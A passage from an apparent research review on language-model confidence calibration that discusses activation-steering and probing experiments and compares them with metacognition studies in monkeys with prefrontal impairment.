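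Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer each rating. This reduced ECE on maths problems from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. They conclude that overconfidence is a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. The result shows that the activations contain information that could improve the reports. But the researchers' probe extracted that information, not the model, and the probe could have picked up signs of difficulty in the wording of the problem. A more direct test of self-monitoring would steer along the accuracy direction and measure whether the model's stated confidence changed accordingly.

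### Pretraining or post-training

Zhao and colleagues studied only post-trained models, as did Kumaran and colleagues in their work on Gemma, so their experiments can't show which stage of training created the signals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen a bias towards high confidence, and propose comparing versions of a model saved at different stages.

Miao and Ungar provide part of such a comparison. They found directions for stated confidence in models that had only been pretrained, and these directions still worked in the post-trained versions. Strong downward steering lowered the post-trained Llama's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. Pretraining therefore seems to be enough to create a direction that controls how sure a model sounds, and post-training leaves it at least partly in place.

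These results warrant caution because the strongest steering added a pattern three-quarters as large as the activations themselves, compared with at most 15% in Kumaran and colleagues' main experiments. Llama's unsteered confidence on the same set of academic questions also differed between two of Miao and Ungar's experiments, at 48.5% in one and 18.7% in the other, so the results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

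The researchers built their steering directions by asking each question with different instructions, such as telling the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and comparing the activations from high and low ratings of the same question. This removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but the direction may represent compliance with an instruction to sound sure or unsure. A model could learn such compliance from human text without learning to connect its confidence to its own chance of being right. It is still unclear when that connection forms.

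### Prefrontal impairment in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys have separated confidence from performance more cleanly. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes work by Miyamoto and colleagues, who temporarily deactivated parts of the frontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging their memories but remembered as well as before. Other groups disrupted the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which impaired monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy on perceptual tasks.

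These monkeys still had the memory or perception needed to answer correctly, but behaved as though they were unsure. Their confidence judgements must therefore depend on something the task itself doesn't need. This fits a second-order account, in which a separate process evaluates the answer. It also fits a first-order account in which the prefrontal cortex merely passes on the strength of a memory, since damage to that connection would impair the judgement but leave the memory intact. Another possibility is that judging confidence is harder than the task, in which case a mild impairment would affect it first. Giving monkeys a competing mental task can impair their confidence judgements without reducing their accuracy, according to the review.

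Gemma's results look similar but support a weaker conclusion. Ablating the line break disrupted its ratings but couldn't have changed its answers, which were already written in the prompt. A closer equivalent would disable the confidence pathway while the model answers new questions and then rates its confidence in each answer. If its ratings stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones but its accuracy held up, the model would show the same separation between confidence and accuracy as the monkeys. If both got worse, as they did when Miao and Ungar steered models that were solving problems and rating their confidence at the same time, the pathway would probably also help produce the answers.
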